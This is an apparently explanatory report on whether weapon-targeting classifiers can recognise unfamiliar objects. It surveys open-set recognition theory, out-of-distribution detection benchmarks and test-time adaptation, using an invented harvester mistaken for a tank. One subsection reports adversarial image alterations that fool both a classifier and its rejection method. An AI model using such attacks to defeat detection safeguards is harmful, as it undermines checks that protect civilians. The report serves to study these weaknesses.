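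The objection has some force, because even close allies use different formulas. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while the United Kingdom uses "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". But Türkiye's point is about current law. States could create a standard of human control by treaty, so its absence from existing law is not in itself a reason against creating one.

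Türkiye added that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data sets. Governments have commercial and military reasons to keep both private, but doing so would make it harder for outsiders to check for the harvester problem, because they could not see which objects were missing from the training data.

### Where the two cases part

The ICRC and Wood both hold that the law of war applies, that people remain responsible for attacks, and that weapons without limits of time and area can be very dangerous. Their cases part on five questions:

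1. Can a classifier detect that an object is new? If it can do so reliably, most harvesters will give the weapon a reason to hold fire, and much of the worry about blind firing disappears.
2. Do laboratory results hold in war? A commander needs an error rate for this sensor in this place, perhaps in snow and against an enemy who is trying to deceive it.
3. Who must verify the target, and when? Approving "tanks in this area" before activation may be enough. If a person must verify each object, a weapon that selects from a category is in serious legal trouble.
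4. Can restrictions on use, or a human supervisor, make up for poor recognition? Limits of time and area help only if they keep the weapon away from unfamiliar objects, and a supervisor helps only by noticing the mistake in time.
5. What can a weapons review prove about objects that nobody thought to test? The case for existing law depends heavily on the answer, because the state that wants the weapon also conducts the review.

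## Can a classifier tell that an object is new?

To reject unfamiliar objects, a classifier needs a number that usually differs between known and unfamiliar objects. Each method of calculating this number assumes something about how the software will represent objects that the developers have never seen. Most of these assumptions fail for the tracked harvester that scored 94% for "tank".

### Open space

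Suppose a classifier takes only two measurements of each vehicle, its length and the length of any tube attached to it. Each vehicle becomes a point on a chart, and the tanks in its training data form a cluster. The classifier divides the chart into one region per category, and the "tank" region usually extends far beyond that cluster. A neural network does something similar with hundreds or thousands of measurements, called features, and it learns what to measure during training.

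In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) call the part of the chart far from any known data "open space" and argue that there is no good basis for labeling anything there. A flat boundary like the one between bicycles and airplanes leaves a lot of open space inside a category. In their example, the classifier labels a raccoon "dog" because it falls on the dogs' side of the boundary.

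Open space risk measures how much of a category's region is of this kind. Let f(x) equal 1 at every point x where the classifier recognizes a tank, and 0 everywhere else. Let O be the part of the "tank" region in open space, and let S be a large ball that contains O and all the training tanks. Then:

R(f) = (∫ f(x) dx over O) ÷ (∫ f(x) dx over S)

The integrals measure volume, or area on the two-measurement chart. Open space risk is the share of the region labelled "tank" that lies far from any training tank. If the region covers 100 square units and 5 of them are near training tanks, the risk is 95%. If developers tighten the boundary until the region covers 8 square units, 3 of them far from any training tank, the risk falls to 37.5%.

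Developers could cut the risk to almost nothing by drawing the boundary tightly around each training picture, but the classifier would then reject nearly every new picture of a tank. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as finding the f that minimizes R(f) + λE(f), where E(f) is the error on the training data and the constant λ sets how heavily that error counts. Their method adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, which confines a category to a slab. Mahdavi and Carvalho object that a slab has no ends, so the space a category occupies is still unbounded.

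Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a task is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training categories ÷ (testing categories + target categories))

Openness is about 39% when a classifier trained to find three kinds of vehicle is tested on those three plus ten others, and about 76% when it is tested on those three plus a hundred others. The authors expect openness to approach 100% for almost any unconstrained real-world task, which surely includes identifying vehicles on farmland in wartime.

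Open space risk counts only volume far from the training data, which is an important limitation for weapons because an unfamiliar object can also lie close to that data. If the harvester's measurements put it among the tanks, it isn't in open space, and a classifier with very low open space risk will still accept it.

### Thresholds on probabilities and raw scores

A threshold on the top softmax probability can reject an unfamiliar object if the classifier spreads probability over several known categories. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that this improves open-set recognition somewhat but doesn't meet its formal definition, because the region where the probability exceeds the threshold can still be unbounded.

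A classifier can instead reject any object whose top raw score falls below a threshold, on the assumption that an unfamiliar object scores low for every known category. This method uses the overall level of the scores, which softmax ignores. A threshold of zero would accept an object with the scores 4, 1 and 0 and reject one with −6, −9 and −10, though softmax gives both the same probabilities. Sun and Dong report that researchers have found raw scores more effective than probabilities for this reason.

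The "energy" score is the natural logarithm of the sum of e raised to each raw score. It is about 4.1 for the first object and −5.9 for the second. But the harvester's raw scores were 4, 1 and 0, the same as the tank's, so no formula that uses only the raw scores can tell the two objects apart.

### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult's method, OpenMax, uses the features behind the scores. As Sun and Dong describe it, developers first compute the average feature values of the training images in each known category. They then measure how far each training image lies from its category's average and fit a curve to the largest of these distances. The curve comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, very large or very small values. It estimates how unusual a new image's distance from the average would be for a real member of the category.

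For each new image, OpenMax lowers a known category's score according to how extreme the image's distance from that category is, and adds the amount removed to the score of an extra category, "unknown". It then applies a softmax to all the scores, including "unknown", to get the final probabilities. The system rejects the image if "unknown" is the most probable category or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

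A simplified version of OpenMax adjusts only the tank score, which is 4 for the harvester. If the harvester's features are far from those of the average tank, OpenMax might move three quarters of that score to "unknown". The scores become 1 for tank, 1 for rocket launcher, 0 for radar vehicle and 3 for unknown. "Unknown" then gets a probability of about 76%, and the weapon does not fire. But if the harvester's features are close to those of the average tank, OpenMax might move only 5% of the tank score. The scores are then 3.8, 1, 0 and 0.2, and "tank" still gets 90%.

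OpenMax's designers proved that it bounds open space risk, because a category's score falls with distance. The proof concerns distant objects, so it does not cover the harvester in the second calculation. Sun and Dong add that many later methods dropped extreme value theory because of the extra computation, and that simple thresholds are still widely used.

### Distance to the training examples

Other methods use distance directly. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, illustrate this with irises. Software that knows two species by the lengths of their petals and sepals can easily flag a third, *setosa*, because its petals are much shorter. This works well for simple measurements, but Dietterich and Guyer write that it has not worked well with the features of deep networks.

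The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's features lie from the average of the nearest known category. It gives more weight to differences in features that normally vary little. Suppose tube length typically varies by half a metre among tanks and hull length by two metres. If the two vary independently, a one-metre difference in tube length adds (1 ÷ 0.5)² = 4 to the squared distance, while one in hull length adds only (1 ÷ 2)² = 0.25. The general formula is (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), where z is the new image's features, μ is the category's average, and Σ describes how the features vary together. The nearest-neighbour method is simpler and measures the distance to individual training images.

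All these methods assume that unfamiliar objects lie far from known ones in feature space. Developers can make this more likely by training the network to pack each known category into a tight cluster, leaving more space between clusters. But this doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar object, such as a harvester, will fall outside the known clusters.

### Training with example outliers

Developers can also collect pictures of things that are not targets and train the network to reject them. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that this performs much better than methods without such pictures, but call their availability a strong assumption. What the network learns from the pictures also has to apply to objects that aren't in them. Pictures of harvesters would probably fix the harvester problem, since harvesters would no longer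 be unfamiliar, but it is less clear whether they would help with a tracked drilling rig.

The outliers most worth adding to training are those that resemble targets, but they can cause problems. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) studied training methods that teach a network to produce small feature values for outliers and large ones for known objects. When the image collections were large and the outliers resembled some known categories, the training also shrank the features of those categories. This "magnitude collapse" destroyed information that later processing could not recover.

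Van den Bergh and colleagues avoided the collapse in their experiments by adding one output category for all the outliers. That is encouraging for a weapons developer, who could add an "other vehicle" category fairly easily. But the researchers also found that small tests did not predict how the methods would perform at large scale, so a developer who tries the idea on a handful of vehicle types may learn little about how it will work with hundreds.

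### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network becomes more confident, rather than less, as inputs become stranger.

These networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw scores change linearly with the input. If all the numbers in an input are multiplied by a growing factor α, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, the gaps between the raw scores normally grow in proportion to α. If the three scores are 2α, α and 0, the top probability is 67% when α is 1 and 99.3% when α is 5, and it approaches 100% as α increases further.

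The theorem covers almost every starting input. It requires that, within each region, no two categories have scores that change with the input in exactly the same way, a condition the authors consider very weak. They conclude that neither a reject option nor rescaling the scores before softmax will catch these inputs. Their proof does not apply to every kind of classifier. In a radial basis function network, an older design, the scores shrink toward zero with distance from the training examples, so the probabilities become nearly equal.

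The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel brightness has a maximum, so Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not directly apply to images. A harvester in an ordinary photograph isn't "far away" in the sense used in the paper's title. The theorem does show that a standard network cannot be relied on to become less confident merely because an input is strange.

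Hein and colleagues proposed training image classifiers on noise. They shuffled the pixels of training pictures or generated random ones, blurred the results, and trained the network to give every category the same probability for these images. They also searched near each noise image for the variant that made the network most confident, and trained on that. The network became less confident about noise and about pictures from unrelated tasks. But it is hard to see why random noise would teach a network much about real objects such as farm machinery.

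### Missing what is familiar

Dietterich and Guyer offer an explanation for the harvester's high score. Their "familiarity hypothesis" is that classifiers with a threshold on the top raw score reject a new object mainly because it lacks familiar features, rather than because it has new ones.

A raw score is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the invented tank classifier has learned two features, tracks and a long tube above them, and each adds 2 to the "tank" score. The developers set the threshold at 3.

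- A family car has neither feature and scores 0, so the system correctly rejects it.
- A tank with its tracks buried in snow scores 2, and the system wrongly rejects it.
- The harvester has tracks and a long unloading pipe. It scores 4, and the system accepts it as a tank.

A person would notice the harvester's glass cab and the wide cutting header at the front. The classifier has no features for these because they weren't needed to tell tanks from rocket launchers and radar vehicles, so the cab and header don't affect the tank score.

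The evidence for the hypothesis is good, though it comes from everyday photographs. In one experiment, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, and tested it on all ten. Known objects strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for new objects.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on eight categories, including dogs, boats and bicycles, and held back seven others, such as cats, cars and buses. They blurred the objects in pictures of known categories to find out which features responded to the object itself, then measured how much each kind of feature lowered the top score for the held-back categories. For the picture with the lowest top score, features linked to the object lowered the score by about 7.5 points compared with a typical known object. Missing familiar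 features accounted for 6.2 of those points, while features that count against a category when they are present accounted for only 0.1. Across all 857 pictures from the held-back categories, the familiar features explained virtually all the variation.

If this carries over to military vehicles, rejection will work best for objects that were unlikely to be confused with a target. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the other cases, in which a new category closely resembles a known one and the classifier confuses them with high confidence. How often that happens has to be measured.

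Dietterich and Guyer suggest that networks need to learn more specific features that new objects will not activate. Developers could pursue this by adding categories that require finer distinctions. For example, a network trained to separate tanks from excavators may learn to detect glass cabs, which might happen to help with harvesters too.

### Ambiguous, unusual or new

Part of the trouble is that these methods don't measure whether an object is new. A threshold on the top probability tests whether one known category scores clearly higher than the others, and a new object can easily pass that test, as the harvester did. Mahdavi and Carvalho point out that classifiers with a reject option traditionally used it for ambiguous inputs, such as an object that could be either a tank or a rocket launcher.

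Distance methods test whether an image's features are unusual, which is also different from testing whether the object is new. A distance method may reject a tank under snow because its features are very unusual, and accept the harvester because its features fall well within the normal range for tanks. More precise estimates of ambiguity or distance would not correct either error, because the estimates may already be right.

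Whether a classifier can tell that an object is new depends on what its network measures, so a better network with better features could help. But ordinary training rewards a network only for separating the known categories from one another. A network can do this perfectly without learning what distinguishes them all from everything else.

### What known objects alone can teach

In general, no algorithm can learn to reject everything that is not a tank, however many pictures of tanks it is given. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* The paper uses the term out-of-distribution detection, but the unfamiliar objects in its setting all belong to new categories, so the results apply to open-set recognition.

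They define "learnable" over a set of situations. Each situation has a population of known objects, a population of unfamiliar ones, and a share of unfamiliar objects among everything the system meets. An algorithm trains on n examples of known objects only. Detection is learnable over the set if some algorithm's expected error is within a margin ε(n) of the best its type of classifier could achieve in every situation. The margin must shrink to zero as n grows.

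The first obstacle is overlap: some inputs could come from either a known or an unfamiliar object. Suppose a classifier has been trained on tanks but not farm machines, and one in ten pictures of each are the same grainy silhouettes, while the rest are easy to tell apart. If 90% of the vehicles in an area are tanks, accepting the silhouettes as tanks is the best policy, with an error rate of 1%. If 90% are farm machines, accepting them gives an error rate of 9%, while rejecting them gives 1%. Pictures of tanks contain no information about which area the weapon will be in, so collecting more of them cannot show which policy is better.

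Fang and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, detection is not learnable if the situations considered include one where known and unfamiliar objects overlap. The share of unfamiliar objects must be unknown in advance, and the type of classifier must be able to get arbitrarily close to zero error on the known objects alone and on the unfamiliar ones alone. Detection is therefore not learnable over the set of all possible situations, except for trivial classifiers that have no choice about what to reject.

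Removing the overlap does not solve the problem. A second theorem covers situations in which no input could come from both populations. Detection is still not learnable if three things are true of the type of classifier:

- For every possible input, at least one classifier of that type would reject it.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a classifier of that type can accept.
- Its VC dimension is finite. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers of that type can divide into "accept" and "reject" in every possible way.

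Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. In ordinary classification, this normally guarantees that enough training data will produce a good classifier. The guarantee fails for detecting new objects, because the training data come from only one side of the boundary the algorithm has to find.

In the 2024 paper, Fang and colleagues proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come from the choice of error measure. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the restrictions on the type of classifier. Even then, the absence of overlap is not enough, because any finite collection of tank pictures leaves gaps, and without further assumptions an unfamiliar object could fall into any of them.

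### What the theorems leave possible

These results concern guarantees over whole sets of situations. They don't show that a given classifier will fail in a given place, and they don't rule out success when developers know something about the unfamiliar objects.

The most useful thing to know is a minimum distance between known and unfamiliar objects. If every unfamiliar object differs from every known one by more than some amount τ, an algorithm can accept everything within τ of a training picture. It will never accept an unfamiliar object, and it will cover more of the known category as training pictures accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works. If the known objects also stay within a region of limited size, developers can calculate in advance how many pictures they need. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar guarantees without a minimum distance if the two populations do not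 overlap and either one varies smoothly, with no sudden jumps in how common neighbouring inputs are.

τ can't be determined from pictures of tanks alone, because measuring how close a harvester comes to a tank requires looking at harvesters too. Fang and colleagues suspect that when new categories resemble known ones, overlap between them may make detection unlearnable in some cases. They call a theory of when detection is feasible an open question.

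Another of their positive results applies when the number of possible inputs is finite. If known and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, a large enough network can then learn to detect the unfamiliar ones. Digital images technically qualify, but the number of possible 100-by-100-pixel pictures with 256 shades of grey has more than 24,000 digits. An algorithm could satisfy this guarantee by memorizing practically every possible picture of a tank, but no developer can supply that many pictures.

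A more practical result applies when developers work with a limited number of populations of known objects. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of these populations, a single classifier can come close to the best possible result on the known objects and on every population of unfamiliar objects in the set. In practice, developers would have to specify which unfamiliar objects might turn up. That is far easier for open sea than for farmland, and the result gives some theoretical support to those who want to judge a weapon by where its commander uses it.

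New objects are harder to recognize when conditions also change. In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) consider new categories that appear while the known objects are changing, as when a harvester appears in the same week as the first snow. Without assumptions about how the known objects change, no algorithm can guarantee better accuracy than chance, even if a perfect classifier exists.

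They do give a method with a guarantee, but it requires three conditions. First, some classifier must be able to separate the new category from the known ones. Second, the known objects must appear only in forms that the training data could have included, though the proportions may differ. Snow-covered tanks, for example, can be more common than in training but cannot be entirely new. Third, developers must have unlabelled pictures from the place of use. Armed forces could sometimes meet this last condition by flying a camera over an area for a few days before activating a weapon there.

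### Adding the new category

In open-world recognition, the system saves the images it rejects, and developers update the classifier once someone has labelled them. The simplest designs assign each image to the category with the nearest average features, so adding a category only requires computing its average. A neural network usually needs more training, and developers then have to check that it still recognizes the old categories and set the rejection threshold again.

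A person has to label the rejected images because "none of these" carries so little information. A week's rejected images might include harvesters, a new model of rocket launcher, and several ordinary tanks under snow. Software can group similar images, but it can't work out from the pictures alone that one group is farm machinery, another is a weapon, and the snowy tanks aren't a new category. If the system created a category for each group and trained on its own guesses, it would learn to treat tanks in winter as something other than tanks.

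For a weapon, the label also has legal consequences. In software, adding "harvester" as a category to avoid is similar to adding "rocket launcher, new model" as a category to attack, but only the second expands what the weapon may strike. Someone has to decide that the new object is a military objective, and the change may require a new weapons review.

Labelling harvesters as a new class can also change how a network scores objects that remain unlabelled. The familiarity hypothesis implies that the network must learn features it didn't need before to separate harvesters from tanks, and some of these may lower the scores of other farm machines too. But the updated system needs open-set recognition as much as the old one did, because the world still contains categories outside the enlarged list.

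The process also depends on the system rejecting the object. A harvester that scores 45% is added to the collection of rejected images, where a person can label it before the next mission. But if the harvester scores 94%, the system records it as a tank, and nobody reviewing the rejected images will see it.

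## How often unfamiliar objects are accepted in image tests

The harvester that scores 94% for "tank" is a made-up example, but researchers have measured how often real classifiers make this kind of mistake. They train a classifier on everyday categories, such as dog breeds and musical instruments, then test it on photographs of things that belong to none of them. The best classifiers rarely mistake very different objects, such as plants, for something they were trained on, but they usually make this mistake with close lookalikes.

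### One abbreviation, two errors

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) uses FPR@95 to mean the share of *known* objects that the system rejects when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Elsewhere, FPR@95 can mean the false acceptance rate at 95%. *TriScore* compares 16 scoring methods on four small open-set tests, three with everyday photographs and one with handwritten digits.

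The three best methods rejected between 48% and 50% of known objects on average. The digit tests lowered that average. The best methods rejected less than 9% of known digits, but every method rejected at least 52% of the known objects in photographs.

A weapon with its threshold set this way would rarely fire at a harvester, but it would also ignore about half of the tanks. Similarly, a threshold of 97% in the invented vehicle test rejected the harvester but also half of the military vehicles. For practical use, Gursoy and Mansard recommend setting the threshold on known objects so that the system rejects 5% of them, which is what "at 95%" normally means.

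### Unfamiliar objects inside ImageNet

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) measured how often classifiers accept unfamiliar objects when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. They took their unfamiliar objects from ImageNet-1k, the standard collection that most image classifiers learn from. It sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and researchers use 50,000 of them for testing. Some of the labels are wrong, and an earlier relabelling project had found 2,597 test images that its annotators could not confidently place in any category.

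Two trained annotators examined each of these images, along with an AI-written description, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and some of the categories the image most resembled. When they disagreed, a third annotator reviewed the image, and it counted only if all three reached the same verdict. They found 655 images that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 categories, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 belonged to a known category, and the annotators could not settle the remaining 980.

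Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested eight classifiers, each with 21 methods for rejecting unfamiliar objects. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best of the 168 combinations still accepted 64.4% of the 655 unfamiliar ones. With ResNet-50, an older network that researchers often use for comparison, the best method accepted 80.2%. Random guessing would accept 95%, so both results are better than chance. But if a tank classifier accepted farm machines at the best combination's rate, it would accept about 129 out of 200.

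These figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the best method for each classifier after seeing the results. The NAC method had the lowest false acceptance rate for one classifier, 73.3%, but with ResNet-50 it accepted 96.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Gursoy and Mansard found the same instability on other collections. The method with the highest AUROC on ResNet-50, about 89%, scored only 67% on another common network. A weapons developer therefore cannot choose a method from published rankings and assume it will work with a different classifier.

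In another respect, the test is harder than ordinary use. The people who labelled ImageNet had mislabelled all 655 images, so the objects in them are easy to confuse with a known category. The false acceptance rate would be much lower for objects picked at random.

### Close relatives of known categories

The table gives the false acceptance rate of EVA02-L on seven collections of unfamiliar images. EVA02-L was the most accurate of the eight classifiers on known objects. Each figure comes from whichever of the 21 methods did best on that collection.

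| Collection of unfamiliar images | False acceptance rate at 95% |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Vaze and colleagues' hard set | 33.1% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Selected rows of the table could support a claim that rejecting unfamiliar objects is either a solved problem or a hopeless one. For example, a contractor who tested a tank classifier on pictures of plants could truthfully report a false acceptance rate of about 1%.

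The classifier accepts 48% of the unfamiliar images in IN1k-OOD and 65% of those in Fi-ImageNet-1k, even though its AUROC is nearly the same on both (about 83% and 84%).

Some photographs that older collections label as unfamiliar also contain known objects, so accepting them is wrongly counted as a mistake. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used samples from which other researchers had removed these photographs, the average false acceptance rate over eleven collections fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. On the hard set of Vaze and colleagues, the rate fell from 33.1% to 24.0%. The false acceptance rates in older papers may therefore be too high.

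Vaze and colleagues sorted unfamiliar categories by how closely they resemble known ones. For birds, they used 312 labelled features, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. A classifier trained on 100 bird species distinguished them from the least similar unfamiliar species with an AUROC of 88.3%, and from more similar ones with an AUROC of 79.3%. For aircraft models, the figures were 90.7% and 82.3%.

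The number of unfamiliar categories mattered far less than their similarity to the familiar ones. On ImageNet, raising the number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by about 0.6 points, while switching from dissimilar categories to similar ones lowered it by five or six. This counts against using the openness formula of Scheirer and colleagues to measure difficulty, since the formula only counts categories. It also suggests that developers of a weapon that might be used on farmland should find the few machines there that look most like tanks, rather than worry equally about all of them.

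Close relatives of a known category are hard to reject because they have most of the features that the classifier uses to recognize it, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. In Fi-ImageNet-1k, 358 of the 655 images show a near relative of the category in the original label, such as another breed of dog or another species of the same genus. With a simple threshold on the top probability, eight models that match pictures with text accepted an average of 83% of these near relatives, but also 76% of the other 297 images. An unrelated object can still look like a known category, as the harvester looks like the tank.

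### Do better classifiers reject better?

In 2021, Vaze and colleagues reported that classifiers that sort known objects better also tend to be better at rejecting unfamiliar ones. Across the standard small tests, the correlation between accuracy on known objects and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight line. Across many network types trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for unfamiliar categories that resemble known ones and 0.63 for those that do not. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99.

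The researchers then used this pattern to improve an ordinary classifier. They trained it for longer and on more varied versions of its pictures, and replaced the threshold on softmax probabilities with one on raw scores. On TinyImageNet, a test with 20 known categories and 180 unfamiliar ones, these changes raised the AUROC from 57.7% to 83.0%, compared with 79.3% for the best specialized method at the time. When they trained a leading specialized method the same way, its advantage over the ordinary classifier almost disappeared.

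Vaze and colleagues suggest that better classifiers have better-calibrated confidence. A well-calibrated classifier that reports 70% confidence is right about 70% of the time, so low confidence is a more reliable warning. This is plausible, but calibration here applies only to objects from the known categories. A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on tanks, rocket launchers and radar vehicles and still assign 94% confidence to its label for the harvester, which belongs to none of those categories.

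Later experiments support part of this. Van den Bergh and colleagues found that a specialized training method called ARPL brought consistent but negligible gains over ordinary training on small tests. They also found that, without example outliers, the benefits of better training and a better scoring method add up, so developers can improve each separately. The raw-score threshold has done less well. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, variants of the Mahalanobis distance gave the lowest false acceptance rate for six of the eight classifiers and beat the raw-score threshold on a seventh.

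Progress in image recognition has made classifiers much better at rejecting unfamiliar objects that look different from known ones, but only somewhat better at rejecting lookalikes. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, accuracy on known objects rose from 84.9% with ResNet-50 to 91.5% with EVA02-L, which removed nearly half of the errors. The false acceptance rate fell only from 80.2% to 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, which contains lookalikes, compared with a fall from an average of 57.1% to 21.2% on 14 other collections of unfamiliar images.

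The false acceptance rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k fell by about 2.3 points for each point of accuracy gained. If that trend stayed linear, a classifier that never confused two known categories would still accept about 45% of the unfamiliar images. This rough extrapolation is weak evidence because it uses only two classifiers, and a new kind of training could break the pattern. But accuracy can't rise above 100%, so not much of this improvement is left.

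Part of the gain may also come from broader training. EVA02-L was trained on a much larger version of ImageNet before its final training on the 1,000 categories, while ResNet-50 was trained only on those 1,000. Vaze and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2021, when a network that had earlier been trained on some of the supposedly unfamiliar categories did better than its accuracy predicted. Objects are not fully unfamiliar to a network if they appeared in its training under another label. In a weapon, broader training would help with common farm machines, which appear in many photographs, but not with rare or new vehicles.

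### Practice with example outliers

Developers can also train a network to reject example outliers, but it was unclear whether this would help it reject other kinds of unfamiliar objects, such as a tracked drilling rig after training on harvesters. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) tested this on three sets of ImageNet categories in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*. They divided each set into known categories, outlier categories for training, and unfamiliar categories that appeared only in the final test. They combined three ways of training a network with five ways of scoring its output.

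Most of the methods were good at rejecting new pictures of the outlier categories used in training, but they tended to do poorly on categories absent from training, especially in the harder sets. Training a system on pictures of harvesters would therefore mostly help it reject harvesters rather than other unfamiliar objects.

Outliers that resemble a target can also cause magnitude collapse. Van den Bergh and colleagues measured this effect with handwritten characters, using some outliers that looked much like the digit 1. With the two training methods prone to the collapse, the system accepted and correctly labelled between 58% and 89% of real 1s, depending on the combination, compared with more than 97% for most other digits. An average over all digits would largely hide this difference. Similarly, a weapon system trained to ignore harvesters could miss a model of tank that resembles them.

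### Images altered to deceive the software

The tests described so far use unaltered photographs. Gursoy and Mansard also tested altered pictures of known objects. They gave an attacker full access to a classifier and to their own rejection method, and let the attacker change the brightness of each pixel by up to 4 levels out of 255, which people rarely notice. The attacker's goal was to make the classifier mislabel the objects without the system rejecting the pictures.

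An attack aimed only at the classifier succeeded on 16% to 77% of the images, depending on the network. An attack that also accounted for the rejection method succeeded on 86% to 99%. Gursoy and Mansard say their method is not robust to this second kind of attack. An enemy who can only paint or cover a vehicle has far less control over the pixels, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

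### Models that adapt while in use

A classifier trained on clear pictures does worse in fog or with a dirty lens. One remedy is to keep adjusting the classifier during use, based on the unlabelled pictures it receives. A well-known method, Tent, changes the classifier slightly after each batch to make its answers more confident. This often improves accuracy, but if some pictures show unfamiliar objects, the classifier may become more confident about those too.

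In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) measured both effects. The known objects came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and the unfamiliar ones were house numbers. They degraded all the pictures with noise, blur and similar faults, and half of each batch showed unfamiliar objects.

Without adaptation, the network classified 81.7% of the known objects correctly, with an AUROC of 77.9%. Tent raised the accuracy to 85.3% but lowered the AUROC to 70.0%. Another method, SoTTA, had the highest accuracy, 86.3%, and the lowest AUROC, 68.1%. Greater accuracy therefore came with worse rejection of unfamiliar objects, contrary to the pattern of 2021. The effect depends on which unfamiliar objects are used. When Li and Shelhamer replaced the house numbers with everyday objects from another collection, Tent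 raised the accuracy and left the AUROC almost unchanged.

The next table shows the results for the house numbers after the researchers added a rejection threshold, chosen to give the best average of the last two columns.

| Method | Known objects sorted correctly, no rejection | Known objects accepted and sorted correctly | Unfamiliar objects rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 85% | 70% | 60% |
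| SoTTA | 86% | 73% | 44% |
| UniEnt+ | 84% | 65% | 90% |

UniEnt+ makes the network more confident about pictures it estimates to show known objects and less confident about the others. It rejected far more unfamiliar objects than the other two methods, but it also rejected more known ones. When the researchers instead chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on known objects, every method accepted almost all the unfamiliar ones.

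These methods also have filters meant to keep unfamiliar pictures from influencing the network, but the filters were unreliable. The filter in one method, SAR, let through about 91% of the unfamiliar pictures, and the filter in another, OSTTA, was right only slightly more than half the time for both known and unfamiliar pictures.

A larger test with ImageNet categories produced even worse results, with AUROCs mostly between 35% and 54%, about the level of guessing. These scores overstate the problem, because the unfamiliar images came from a set that other researchers had assembled to fool ResNet-50, and most of the adapting networks were versions of ResNet-50. A more modern network reached about 70%. When whole batches contained only unfamiliar objects, the network grew more confident about them as it adapted. A weapon that adapted over farmland with no tanks might do the same with farm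 machines.

The researchers improved detection of unfamiliar objects by replacing softmax with the sigmoid, a formula that gives each category a separate probability, so all of them can be low at once. With Tent and the house numbers, the switch raised the AUROC from 70.0% to 83.0% and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Accuracy fell more in several other tests.

### Finding the object first

The classifiers in these tests label each picture they receive. A weapon's camera usually captures a whole scene, so the software must also find the objects in it. An object detector marks regions of the image and labels each one as a known category or as "background".

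The background label works as a "none of these" option. As Bisgin and colleagues describe, detectors take many examples of background from their training images, and many detectors have an extra output for it. If harvesters appeared unlabelled in those images, the detector was trained to reject them. Otherwise, it has to generalize from background such as hedges and barns to a harvester, and the poor results with categories absent from training give little reason to expect that it will.

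A detector can make two mistakes with an unfamiliar object. It can label the harvester a tank, with the same consequences as before, or treat it as background and not report it. In the second case, the weapon doesn't fire at the harvester, which is the right result, but the software has also failed to register a civilian machine, probably with a driver inside, near whatever the weapon attacks next.

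A detector examines every frame of a video, so it also has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it mistakes a particular harvester for a tank in 5% of frames. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one in 20 frames would be about 64%, but successive frames look alike, so mistakes tend to cluster. Designers can guard against brief mistakes by requiring the same label over many frames before the weapon may fire, but this does not protect a harvester that looks like a tank throughout.

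False acceptance rates measured on classifiers do not directly apply to detectors. A detector may do better because its training includes backgrounds, or worse because the objects in its images are small and partly hidden.

### A list of words is still a list

Vision-language models seem to offer a solution. Developers train them on very large numbers of captioned images, mostly from the web, which show far more than 1,000 kinds of object. The models in these tests are of the type OpenAI introduced with CLIP in 2021. They turn a picture and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. To build a classifier, a developer only has to type the category names, and the model picks the name whose list is most similar to the picture's.

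The result is still a closed-set classifier. Suppose a developer types "tank", "rocket launcher" and "radar vehicle", and the picture of the harvester scores similarities of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.21 with those names. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' set-up, the software divides each similarity by 0.01, which gives 25, 22 and 21, and then applies softmax. The gaps between these scores are the same as between 4, 1 and 0, so "tank" again gets 94%. The model's training data may have included thousands of harvesters, but it cannot answer "harvester" because that word is not on the list.

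On Fi-ImageNet-1k, eight of these models did no better than ordinary classifiers. With methods that use only the names of the 1,000 known categories, the lowest false acceptance rates ranged from 71.8% to 87.0%.

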